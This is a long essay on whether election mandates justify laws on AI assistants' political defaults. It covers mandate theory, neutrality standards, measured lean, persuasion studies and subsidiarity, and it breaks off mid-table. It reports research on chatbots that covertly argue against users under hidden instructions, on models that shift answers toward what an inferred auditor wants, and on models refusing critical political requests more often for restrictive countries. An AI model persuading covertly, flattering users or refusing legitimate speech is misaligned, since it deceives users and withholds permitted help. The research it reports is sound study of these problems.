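Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, broke down the usual claim to a presidential mandate into four steps:

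1. The election gives the winner constitutional and legal authority.
2. It shows which candidate the largest group of voters wanted.
3. It shows that a clear majority wanted the winner because of the winner's policies, and wants those policies carried out.
4. When the president and Congress disagree, the president's policies should therefore prevail.

Dahl accepts the first two steps. The third may be false, because ballots don't record anyone's reasons, and the fourth depends on it.

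On election night in 1980, Ronald Reagan's running mate, George H. W. Bush, announced a mandate for peace, prosperity, opportunity and much else. Reagan had won 50.9% of the vote, and Democrats had won just over half of the House vote that day. Surveys later showed that many of Reagan's voters had mainly wanted to get rid of Jimmy Carter.

Landslides are not much better as evidence. The political scientist Stanley Kelley studied surveys from 1964 and 1972, when Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon each won about 61% of the vote. When people gave their reasons for liking the winner or his party, no major policy came up in more than 21% of the answers. Yet on some of these issues, large majorities of the people who cared about them agreed with the winner. A policy can therefore be popular and still have little to do with its sponsor's easy victory.

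The test in Kelley's 1983 book is demanding, because a voter may approve of a policy without thinking to mention it, so the 21% figure probably understates how much policies mattered. But a politician who claims a mandate needs evidence that policies mattered, and usually makes the claim years before anyone has analysed the surveys.

In Dahl's view, an election gives a president "the legitimate authority, right, and opportunity" to try to get policies adopted by constitutional means, and it gives members of Congress the same. Any of them may argue that a policy is good and that most citizens support it, but none has a special right to say what the voters meant. On this account, the party in the invented case may introduce its law and pass it if it has the votes in parliament, but it can't dismiss its critics by saying that the country has already decided.

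### Mandates in parliamentary systems

Dahl was writing about presidents. A party that publishes a manifesto and then controls parliament might seem to have a better claim. McDonald, Mendes and Budge, in *What Are Elections For?*, set out six conditions for it:

- The parties offer different policies.
- Voters know what the differences are.
- They vote on the basis of those differences.
- A majority of them back one party.
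- The electoral system turns that majority into a government.
- The government does what it promised.

If any of these fails, there is no mandate. The study checked whether voting majorities produced governments in 254 elections in 20 democracies between about 1950 and 1995. In the five countries that elect one member per district, only 10.9% of elections gave a majority government to a party that most voters had backed. In 64.5%, the party with the most votes won control with less than half of the vote, and in another 10%, control went to a party that had come second.

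Proportional systems produced governments with majority support more often, in 53.7% of cases. But nearly all of these governments were coalitions that the parties formed after the election.

McDonald and colleagues think elections can still confer a weaker "median mandate". If people's positions on an issue can be arranged along a line, a majority would prefer the middle person's position to any alternative. Suppose 35 of 100 voters want AI assistants to describe the nation's history favourably, 40 want balance and 25 want criticism. Balance beats the favourable default by 65 to 35 and the critical one by 75 to 25, provided people at each end prefer balance to the opposite extreme. A party that wants the favourable default could still win the election on its tax plans. The researchers use a single left-right line, and opinions about assistants may not fit on it.

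### Winning the election and losing every issue

The mismatch between votes for a party and support for its policies can be much worse than this. For example, five voters might choose between two parties on three issues, one of which is the values of AI assistants. Party Y promises "patriotic AI", and party X would leave assistants alone. Each voter backs the party they agree with on most issues.

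| Voter | Tax | Hospitals | Assistants | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 2 | Y | X | Y | Y |
| 3 | Y | Y | X | Y |
| 4 | X | X | X | X |
| 5 | X | X | X | X |
| Majority | X | X | X | Y |

Party Y wins the election by three votes to two, but voters disagree with it by three to two on each of three issues: tax, hospitals and assistants. Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, describes this pattern as the strict version of the Ostrogorski paradox. The paradox is named after Moisei Ostrogorski, who published a critique of party politics in 1902.

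Such an extreme result would be very unusual. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* puts the chance below 2% for three issues and a large electorate, and near zero for four. A milder version, in which the winning party disagrees with the majority on most issues, is more common. Mbih and Valeu (2016) found in *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité aux paradoxes d'Anscombe* that it occurs about 17% of the time with three issues, assuming every possible division of opinion is equally likely.

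A party's claim to a mandate on AI fails if most voters disagree with it on AI, even if they agree with it on everything else. If every voter's opinion on each of three issues were an independent coin toss, the winner of a large election would hold the minority view on any given issue a third of the time. With eleven issues the figure is about 42%, close to the 50% at which the result would be worthless as a guide. Elections are more informative than this in practice, because someone who likes a party's tax policy often likes its other policies too. But voters' opinions on a new subject such as AI assistants may not yet be related to their opinions on other issues.

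Voters also don't care about every issue equally. If voter 1 cared more about hospitals than about the other two issues combined, we could infer nothing about her view of assistants from her vote for Y.

Y can still answer its critics. Suppose parliament ignored the party vote and adopted the majority's view on each issue, which here means X's whole programme. Voters 1, 2 and 3 would then each lose on two of the three issues. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) calls this outcome Anscombe's paradox, in which most voters would be happier if every decision were reversed. Y's supporters preferred its programme as a whole to X's. That entitles Y to govern, but it doesn't give Y a majority for its policy on assistants.

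### Counting the people who stayed at home

Some philosophers think that the size of a victory matters even if voters' reasons are unclear. In *The Paradox of Voting and the Ethics of Political Representation*, Guerrero (2010) measures a representative's support as the share of all adults in the area who voted for her. The more support she has, the more she may act as a trustee, who does what she thinks best. With less support, she should act more like a delegate, who does what her constituents currently prefer.

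Guerrero wants trustees for practical reasons. Representatives have staff, time and confidential information, and they can judge when to give up one goal to achieve another. Strong support earns them the freedom to use these advantages.

The measure concerns individual representatives, so applying it to a national government stretches it a little. Donald Trump won 77.3 million votes in 2024, according to official returns, and the Census Bureau estimated that the United States had about 267 million adults. Labour won 9.7 million votes in Britain's general election that year, out of roughly 55 million adults.

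| Winner | Share of votes | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson, 1964 | 61% | 38% |
| Trump, 2024 | 49.8% | 29% |
| Labour, 2024 | 33.7% | 18% |
| The "patriotic AI" party, if 60% of adults voted | 52% | 31% |

Labour's 18% gave it 63% of the seats in the House of Commons. By Guerrero's standard, Labour, Trump and the party in the invented case should all pay close attention to current opinion before doing anything contentious. Turnout matters as much as the margin. If 80% of adults had voted, a party with 45% of the vote would have had the support of 36% of adults, which is more than the invented party has with 52% of the vote.

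The measure treats someone who stayed at home contentedly the same as someone who voted for the opposition. *Voting as communicating* (McMurray, 2017) describes a model in which people with moderate opinions abstain on purpose, to avoid encouraging either side to go too far. In that model a large victory authorises bold policies, because each vote is evidence about which policy is best. The model assumes that one policy is best for everybody and that the candidates want to find it. Neither assumption fits an argument about how to remember a country's past.

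Deference to current opinion restrains a government whose plans are unpopular, but it does not protect the expelled families if most people like the idea of "patriotic AI".

### Support that changes

Arvan (2017), in *The Rationality of Voting and Duties of Elected Officials*, accepts most of Guerrero's argument but thinks an election is the wrong way to measure support. People can back a politician while disliking some of their policies, and they change their minds after polling day. Barack Obama won 52.9% of the vote in 2008. A slight majority supported his health care plan early in his presidency, but within months support fell well below half, although Obama himself remained fairly popular.

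In Arvan's view, winning an election gives politicians a temporary mandate for their whole programme. After that, repeated, independent opinion polls are the best guide to support for each policy, and the lower that support falls, the more officials should defer to public opinion. Oddly, this view often gives swing voters a reason not to vote, since their votes would strengthen a programme they only half like.

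The US midterm elections of November 2026 show why this correction matters. Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2024. Two years later Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so the president's party had plainly lost support. It is much less clear that voters were rejecting Trump's order on "woke AI" or the FTC's draft on accuracy. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates from both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, none of which concerns political slant. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

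A midterm is another vote on whole programmes, so Democrats can't use one to claim a mandate to make AI assistants more progressive. Trump couldn't show from the 2024 election that voters wanted assistants to be less progressive, for the same reason. Applying Arvan's test would mean asking people several times how they want assistants to handle contested questions. The 2026 polls about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon were about single policies, as Arvan recommends, but those policies concerned military uses.

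Many people have never thought about an assistant's defaults, so their answers to a poll may depend heavily on how the question is worded. A deliberative poll would be better evidence. Following every monthly poll would also force companies to keep rewriting their defaults, so it would be sensible for a government to wait until opinion had settled.

### Do narrow winners hold back?

Close national results are now normal in the United States. Control of Congress and the White House has come to depend on slimmer margins, even though most individual races still end in comfortable wins, according to research on more than 35,000 federal elections since the Civil War reported in UCLA Anderson Review. Whether narrow winners have real mandates would matter less if they chose to act cautiously.

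Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, found no sign of such caution in the House of Representatives between 1946 and 1995. They compared districts that Democrats barely won with those that Democrats barely lost. Luck largely settles such close contests, so the two groups of districts were similar. But the party that holds a seat has an advantage in the next election, so electoral strength varied almost at random between the two groups.

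Lee and colleagues found that electoral strength made no difference to how moderately members of Congress voted, after allowing for Democrats voting more liberally than Republicans whatever their position. If the need for votes pushed politicians towards the centre, those in a weak position should have voted more moderately. Voters instead chose between two sets of policies without changing either. Matsusaka (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about legislators' votes on individual issues. Legislators usually share the general ideology of their districts, but they then follow their own, largely regardless of what constituents want on the issue.

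Other evidence points the opposite way. Faravelli, Man and Walsh (2015), in *Mandate and paternalism*, start from the finding that US representatives with larger victory margins vote in a more partisan way on average. Safe districts might elect more partisan people, but that explanation fits less well with McMurray's description of the finding, in which votes shift in proportion to the latest margin. Lee and colleagues also studied the advantage a party gets from holding a seat, while Faravelli and colleagues were interested in the size of the last win.

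In *Comparing Competing Theories on the Causes of Mandate Perceptions*, Grossback, Peterson and Stimson (2005) studied how Congress treats a president, using every Congress elected from 1960 onwards. They estimated how liberal each member's votes usually were, then counted the members whose votes leaned unusually far towards the winning side at the start of the session.

Members responded mostly to signs that public opinion had changed. About 40 more of them shifted when the presidency changed parties, and about 19 more when a chamber of Congress did. About 45 fewer shifted when the president had won less than half the vote. A big margin for a party that already held the White House brought no extra support, perhaps because members learned nothing new from it.

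In earlier work, the same researchers had included 1980 among the elections that Congress treated as mandates. Dahl is surely right that Reagan's voters had not endorsed his programme, so politicians can act on a mandate that never existed. Something similar could happen in 2027, since a change of control in both houses is the sort of signal that Grossback and colleagues found members responding to.

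Together, these studies suggest that a narrow win restrains a leader mainly by making other politicians less cooperative. That is little protection against an executive order, which doesn't need Congress's cooperation, or against a disciplined party with a majority in parliament.

Wodak (2023), in *The Democratic Imperative to Make Margins Matter*, would build the restraint into the legislature by weighting each member's vote by their margin of victory. Suppose one party wins two districts by 51 to 49 and loses a third by 80 to 20. It controls the legislature by two seats to one with 41% of the votes. Under Wodak's system, its two members would have a combined weight of 4, and their opponent would have 60. This would stop a party from governing against the majority of voters, but it would not show what those voters wanted from AI assistants any more clearly.

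### Asking for more than half

A country could instead require a larger majority for laws on what assistants say. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, explains how to choose the size of such a majority. As the required majority rises, each person suffers less harm from decisions that others impose on them, and none if everyone must agree. But reaching a decision takes more time and bargaining, and this increase is steep near unanimity. The best rule minimises the total of the harm and the effort of deciding.

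The numbers below are invented.

| Votes needed | Cost of being overruled | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 67% | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| 75% | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Here a two-thirds rule is best. If urgency made the burden of reaching agreement four times as great, a simple majority would be best, with a total burden of 80 compared with 94 for two-thirds.

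This gives a reason to treat viewpoint rules and floor rules differently. Delay is harmful when assistants are helping people abuse children, and almost nobody minds a ban on that. A law on how assistants describe the nation's past can wait, and the people it overrules may mind a great deal. The case for requiring a supermajority is therefore stronger for "patriotic AI" than for most of what a parliament does.

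There is also a mathematical argument for asking for three-quarters. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) notes that Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the majorities on the issues average at least 75%. If more than half the voters lost on more than half the issues, more than a quarter of all their opinions would be on the losing side, so the average majority would be below 75%. In the five-voter example, each majority was only 60%.

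A supermajority rule violates the condition in May's theorem that options be treated equally. For AI assistants, it would favour the defaults the companies chose, so someone who thinks those defaults are slanted will not regard the rule as neutral.

The threshold also has to measure support, which a party's share of seats can overstate. Labour won 63% of Commons seats with a third of the vote, which would have been enough to meet a 60% threshold. Hungary's two-thirds rule did not stop Fidesz from choosing the whole Media Council. Requiring support from at least two parties would make it harder for one winner to act alone. Even a rule that truly required two-thirds support might not help a persistent minority.

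### What a real mandate would look like

None of this makes a mandate impossible. Ramelet (2020), in *Why Voting Does Not Imply Consenting*, argues that people's motives for voting can't be deduced from the vote itself, and that the only way to discover them is to ask. A party that wanted to prove a mandate for a rule on assistants would need evidence of several kinds:

- Before the election it said what the rule would be, including which assistants it covered and which way they would lean.
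- Its main rival took a different position, so that voters had a choice.
- Surveys at the time showed that most voters knew about the difference.
- A majority of all voters, not only the party's own, supported the rule.
- A good number of them gave it as a reason for their vote.
- Support held up in later polls, after people had seen the answers that the rule produced.

Andrew Jackson came fairly close to winning a mandate for a specific policy in 1832. He had vetoed a bill to renew the charter of the Bank of the United States, and the bank became the main issue of the presidential election. Dahl records that even some opponents privately regarded his victory as something like a popular ratification of the policy. There were no surveys to confirm this. Péter Magyar's promise about Hungary's state news was just as specific, though many Hungarians may have voted for his party for other reasons.

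Researchers could estimate how many votes a promise on AI gains or loses by asking people to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates whose policies vary at random. Suppose they found that, in the invented country, promising "patriotic AI" lost the party one point. The party would then have won its 52% despite the promise, because of something else in its manifesto. If the promise added five points, the party would have lost without it, and could fairly say that the promise had won it the election. It would still need to know whether most voters wanted the law, since five voters in a hundred can decide a close race even if the other 95 vote on other issues, such as tax.

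## Whether an assistant can be neutral, and how much its defaults matter

A government that can't show a mandate for its own view of history could make the more modest claim that it only wants AI assistants to be neutral. If a neutral setting exists, a law requiring it imposes little on anybody. If none exists, any law on the matter favours somebody, and so does having no law, because that keeps whatever slant the companies have built in.

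### Four meanings of "neutral"

If an American asks whether the state should execute murderers, an assistant could refuse to answer, as it would refuse political requests from every side. It could also give each side equal space, match public opinion, or report the facts accurately no matter whom they help.

| Meaning | What the assistant does | Who could call it slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Equal refusal | Declines to discuss the subject or to write a speech for either side | Anyone who wants to change the present law |
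| Equal space | Gives the best case for and the best case against, at the same length | People who think one side is indefensible |
| Public opinion | Says yes, but not emphatically, because a small majority of Americans agree | The large minority who disagree |
| Accuracy | Reports what researchers know about deterrence and wrongful convictions, without a verdict | Whichever side the facts embarrass |

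Public opinion is the least stable of these standards. Gallup found that 80% of Americans supported the death penalty in 1994 and 53% in 2024. An assistant that matched public opinion would have given a much less confident answer in 2024 than in 1994, although the main arguments had hardly changed.

Accuracy alone can't settle a question like whether to keep the death penalty. The US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that existing studies could not show whether executions raise murder rates, lower them or make no difference. An assistant can report that, but the user still has to weigh the risk of killing an innocent person against what a murderer deserves. The political scientist Andrew Hall told the Washington Post that on most political questions, people start from the facts and then add their values (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*).

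Accuracy is a better standard than neutrality on settled questions of fact, which is why the BBC's due impartiality doesn't require balance on them. Trump's order on "woke AI" likewise calls for both truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

Testers can check whether an assistant refuses opposing sides equally by sending it matching requests from each. *Clash of Languages* (2026) uses a method from Anthropic in which another AI model judges each pair of answers for even-handedness, refusals and hedging. An assistant fails if, for example, it writes the essay against the death penalty but loads the essay in favour with caveats. The study found that a model's neutrality also shifts with the language of the request.

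### Why full neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of these standards is politically neutral. The middle ground is itself a political position, silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger, and even the ideal of neutrality favours values such as tolerance. Training data and the people who rate answers also have biases, and because a model's answers vary at random, a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

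They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer:

- Refusal: the assistant declines to answer.
- Avoidance: it offers related information without answering the question.
- Reasonable pluralism: it sets out all the reasonable views.
- Output transparency: it takes a side but labels the answer as biased.

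Three more apply to an assistant's behaviour as a whole:

- Uniform neutrality: it treats users alike whatever their politics, and treats comparable politicians alike.
- Reflective neutrality: it mirrors each user's own leanings.
- System transparency: its developer publishes its known biases.

The last, neutrality through diversity, applies to the whole market, where assistants with different slants compete.

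Each technique has drawbacks. Refusal is safe but unhelpful, and could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Pluralism can give the user too much to read or make weak claims seem more credible than they are. Some techniques also conflict, since an assistant can't both ignore a user's politics and mirror them.

Fisher and colleagues tested models that companies have since replaced. GPT-4o gave several views in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same for 68.8% of questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where the researchers wanted a straight answer. Training for balance can therefore lead a model to present widely accepted rights as open to debate.

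Their argument refutes a government's claim that its balance rule is above politics, but it doesn't show that all rules are equally partisan. Rawls distinguished neutral aims from neutral effects. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that he thought neutral effects impossible, because institutions such as schools inevitably tilt the social climate toward some views. A government can still avoid trying to favor one side. The "patriotic AI" law is openly meant to favor one side, while a law requiring several accounts of the past would at least keep the expelled families' account in the answer.

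### Answers that both sides approve of

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a testable definition of neutrality in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. An answer is neutral if people on opposite sides approve of it equally, and if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less.

The researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans, took ten questions about each from Reddit, and collected answers from five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write one-sided answers and a "balanced" answer with a short paragraph for each side. 7,434 people each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale, shown here as 0 to 100.

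| Answer | Approval on the liberal side | Approval on the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 72 | 60 |
| Llama, default | 70 | 59 |
| Claude, default | 70 | 64 |
| Gemini, default | 69 | 62 |
| Grok, default | 61 | 60 |
| GPT, balanced | 69 | 68 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 75 | 47 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 48 | 74 |

Grok's default was even but not especially popular with anyone. Each side approved of the balanced answer nearly as much as one written to agree with that side, with approval less than 10% lower on average. On abortion, though, conservatives' approval was 26% lower, and on moving police funds to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all, including one participant who wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

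On this evidence, a balance rule would have little downside for most users on most issues. Equal approval doesn't make an answer true, which is why Stray and colleagues left out purely factual disputes. The measure also gives both sides equal weight whatever their size, which would help a fringe movement as much as a persistent minority, and somebody has to decide which groups count as sides.

### Which way do assistants lean?

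In the United States, most measurements find that AI models lean left. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, so Republican sensitivity can't be the whole explanation. Telling the models to be neutral made their answers seem more neutral, so companies could reduce the slant with little effort.

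*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested the public-opinion standard by comparing 41 models' survey answers with those of 60,000 Americans. Every model was on the Democratic side of the scale, and Grok models were the most conservative on average.

In June 2026, Schaul asked six models questions similar to those in the Stanford study, limited answers to 30 words, and checked by hand which side's arguments appeared. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments: 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even for Arya, which the right-wing site Gab sells as conservative, the share was 50%. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support.

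Thirty words leave little room for two sides. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the results. The Decoder also objects that on some of these topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. Giving both sides equal space can lead a model to argue for aggression. Gemini, the most balanced model, was the only one to offer an argument for conquering foreign territory for its resources.

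The results of neutrality tests depend heavily on how testers ask. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), the research studio Convovo ordered two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project, covers ordinary use instead. Princeton researchers had 160 people ask ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts just before the vote. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

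The Princeton researchers also found that turning on ChatGPT's memory of past chats moved its answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary). This shift is small, but it means there is no single default to inspect. The audits may also reflect models adjusting their answers to whoever is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left on three different tests, but that their answers shifted a good deal when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican.

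The lean also depends on the country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) covers about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish issues. All but Grok usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics. In Germany, *Polistemics* (2026) tested how even-handedly models explained the parties' positions from good information. Party-level scores ranged from 94% to 99%, but explaining positions fairly is easier than giving opinions fairly.

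An American government that complains of a leftward slant therefore has evidence for its complaint. That evidence supports asking for balance or for disclosure of the slant, but not replacing a left-leaning default with a right-leaning one. Accuracy may be the more urgent problem. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which nearly 36% of four assistants' answers about elections contained a factual error.

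### How far assistants change people's minds

A slant matters less if it doesn't persuade anyone. The best test under everyday conditions comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

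One group kept the ordinary chatbot. A second group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The third group used the ordinary chatbot, then had one final conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shift was about 1 percentage point, with an uncertainty range from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The single open conversation moved opinion by 21 points.

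Part of the difference arose because the covert chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more, but 40% of the covert group still never saw basic income mentioned. Passing mentions also had little effect on those who saw them. Participants whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many conversations mentioning basic income as those whose topics gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

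Across four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI models were more persuasive in conversation than every kind of human persuader tested. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. In a test with real money, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence in the pound, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

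The models' advantage seems to come from how much they said. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they did no better than the debaters. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell which partners were making things up. Among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

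### From one conversation to a national default

The "patriotic AI" law falls somewhere between these experiments. Its default would be public and would appear only when users asked about history, and the assistant would not be trying to win an argument.

A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues is a closer match. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable account moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about half as much as the open conversation on basic income, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later. So a favourable default can probably influence people who ask about the subject.

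Few people may ask an assistant about political issues. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the researchers' platform, and abortion in 0.04%. If one adult in ten asked an assistant about the nation's past before an election, and its default moved each of them by 10 points, opinion across the country would shift by 1 point.

It is uncertain whether the effect would build up over years of exposure. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no sign that it was growing, and Hackenburg's follow-up suggests that opinions drift back. But a permanent default influences people again each time they ask, and schoolchildren doing homework may have no earlier opinion to return to. People also influence one another. In simulations, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that when many people let a slanted AI reword what they write, the shift in average opinion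 can grow to as much as 8.9 times the AI's initial push. That is the largest figure from a mathematical model, so it shows only that a small bias can grow.

A law would also remove one of the main checks on companies. Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that slants its assistant risks losing customers. If every large assistant must have the same slant, those customers have few alternatives. Disclosure might help. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that warning people about a chatbot's bias made it less persuasive.

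A government may have more effective ways to use such a law than slanting answers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever controls the models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A rule that let assistants write leaflets for the government's supporters but not for its critics would deny the critics a very capable campaigning tool, even if no user ever read a slanted answer.

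We can't tell from any of this whether a default could decide an election. The margin of error around the covert effect includes both zero and the two votes in a hundred that kept the governing party in office in the earlier example of Ely's argument. The effect is also on support for a policy, which is different from voting for a party.

### A study that could settle it

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that logs of real conversations capture natural behaviour well but aren't designed to show what caused what. To measure the effect of defaults, researchers would need to assign them at random in an assistant people already use, giving one group a favourable account of a disputed subject and another a balanced one. They would have to follow both groups for several years, through at least one election, and measure votes as well as opinions. A simple version would need about 39,000 people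 in each group to detect a 1-point difference reliably. Assigning whole towns instead of individuals would also capture what people pass on to their neighbours, but would require even more participants.

Participants would have to agree to receive slanted answers, and knowing about the slant could weaken its effect. A government that passed the law anyway could provide better evidence by introducing the default one region at a time, in random order, while independent researchers surveyed regions with the default and those without it yet.

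## Which level of government should decide

An election gives the winners a claim only on the people who could vote in it, but one AI model may serve users all over the world. If a company retrained its model to obey the "patriotic AI" law, people in a neighbouring country might get an account of a war that flatters the side their grandparents fought against. They have no vote in the elections that decide whether such a law is passed or repealed.

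Moving every decision up to a level that covers all users would require a world parliament, which does not exist and would give each voter almost no influence. The usual principle for choosing between levels is subsidiarity, which gives a decision to the lowest level able to make it well.

### Two sources of subsidiarity

The best-known statement of the principle is in Pope Pius XI's 1931 encyclical *Quadragesimo anno*, a letter on the social order. Pius thought that individualism had wrecked the associations that once stood between citizens and the state, and that the state had taken on more work than it could handle. He called it unjust to assign a higher body work that a lower one can do, just as it is wrong to take from individuals work they can do for themselves. He wrote that higher bodies should help lower ones and "never destroy and absorb them".

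He still left many tasks to higher bodies. Some belong to the state because only the state can carry them out, and he accepted that small associations could no longer do many others because conditions had changed. His lower bodies included trades and professions as well as local authorities, so on his view a teachers' association might have some claim to decide how an AI assistant behaves in classrooms.

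The Treaty on European Union, signed in 1992, made subsidiarity a legal rule for dividing power between the EU and its member states. As the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* explains, the rule applies where the two share power, for example over consumer protection. Under Article 5(3), the EU may act only if a proposal passes both parts of a test:

- Necessity: the member states can't sufficiently achieve the aim themselves, whether nationally, regionally or locally.
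- Added value: the EU can achieve it better, because of the scale or effects of the action.

The European Union's *Protocol (No 2) on the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity* (2016) gives national parliaments eight weeks to object to a draft law. Each parliament has two votes, which makes 54 across the 27 countries. If objections reach a third of the votes, normally 18 (a "yellow card"), the European Commission must review its proposal and give reasons for keeping, amending or withdrawing it. If they reach 28 votes (an "orange card"), the EU's own lawmakers must also consider the complaint. They can then stop the proposal by a majority of votes cast in the European Parliament, or with 55% of the members of the Council, where national governments sit.

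National parliaments have issued three yellow cards and no orange ones. The European Commission says in *Subsidiarity control mechanism* that it withdrew the first proposal, on the right to strike, for lack of political support, and that the proposal did not breach subsidiarity. It kept the other two proposals. The European Parliament complained in *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) that there was little evidence that objections led the Commission to change its proposals much. A 2021 working paper found that the EU's Court of Justice had never struck down a law for breaching subsidiarity. In practice, subsidiarity requires the higher level of government to justify its actions but rarely prevents them.

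The two reasons to prefer the lower level can conflict. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on whether a highly capable AI could hold governing authority, distinguishes efficiency from self-determination. Efficiency, which is mostly what the EU's test measures, favours the higher level whenever a problem exceeds the lower one's capacity. Self-determination gives a community a claim to run its own affairs even if somebody else would run them better.

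### The test applied to four rules

The same two questions work for any pair of levels, including a country and the world.

| Rule | Can a country manage alone? | Does a higher level add much? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help with weapons of mass destruction | No | Yes | The world, by treaty |
| Child safety | Partly | Yes, for a minimum standard | Minimum set internationally, details nationally |
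| Election information | Yes | Only as a safeguard | Whoever runs the election |
| Treatment of national history | Yes | No | The country at most, and often users |

Weapons are the clearest case for an international rule. If 190 countries banned AI assistants from explaining how to make a biological weapon and five did not, someone could get the instructions in one of the five and attack any of the 190. Without a treaty, the AI companies and the few countries where they are based decide. No election gives those countries a mandate over foreigners, but they hardly need one for a minimum rule that nearly everyone abroad would also want.

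Different child safety rules belong at different levels of government. A service in a country with lax rules can easily supply abusive images of children to users in other countries, which is a good reason for a common international minimum. The age at which a child may use an AI assistant without a parent's consent mainly affects local families, so countries can reasonably choose different ages.

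Decisions about election information belong at a lower level of government, because registration deadlines and polling places can differ even within a country, as they do between US states. But the governing party at that level has the most to gain from slanted answers, so an independent electoral commission should supply the facts. A higher level could help by forbidding governments to interfere, much as the European Media Freedom Act does for public broadcasters.

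A rule on national history set above the national level fails the necessity part, since a country doesn't need outside help to describe its own past. The principle also applies below the national level, so the national government doesn't automatically get to decide either. It can decide what state schools teach, but to set an AI default for every adult, it would have to explain why users can't choose for themselves. A country's account of a war also concerns the country it fought, which is a reason to apply any such default only within the borders of the country that sets it.

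### How one country's limits may reach another

A default can be hard to keep within a country's borders. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the July study of ten commercial models queried from Australia, suggests that a country's restrictions may spread even when nobody outside it has adopted them.

The Board compared five countries that enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In March 2026 it sent each model seven requests in English about four targets per country, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. It repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 answers.

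Two of the requests were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the target had done a good job. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick about such violence.

| Request | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Flyers and limericks | 14% | 34% |
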